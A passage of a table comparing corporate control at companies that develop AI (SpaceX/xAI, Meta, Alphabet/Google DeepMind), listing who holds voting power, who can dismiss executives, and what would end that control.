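| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk, with about 84% of the votes | In practice, only Musk | Musk | Losing his voting majority |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 60% of the votes | The board, but only for as long as Zuckerberg accepts it | Zuckerberg | Losing his voting majority; leaving his job isn't enough |
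| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Page and Brin, if they agree | Pichai can dismiss Hassabis; the board can dismiss Pichai | The board for Hassabis; Page and Brin, by replacing directors, for either man | Page and Brin losing their joint majority |
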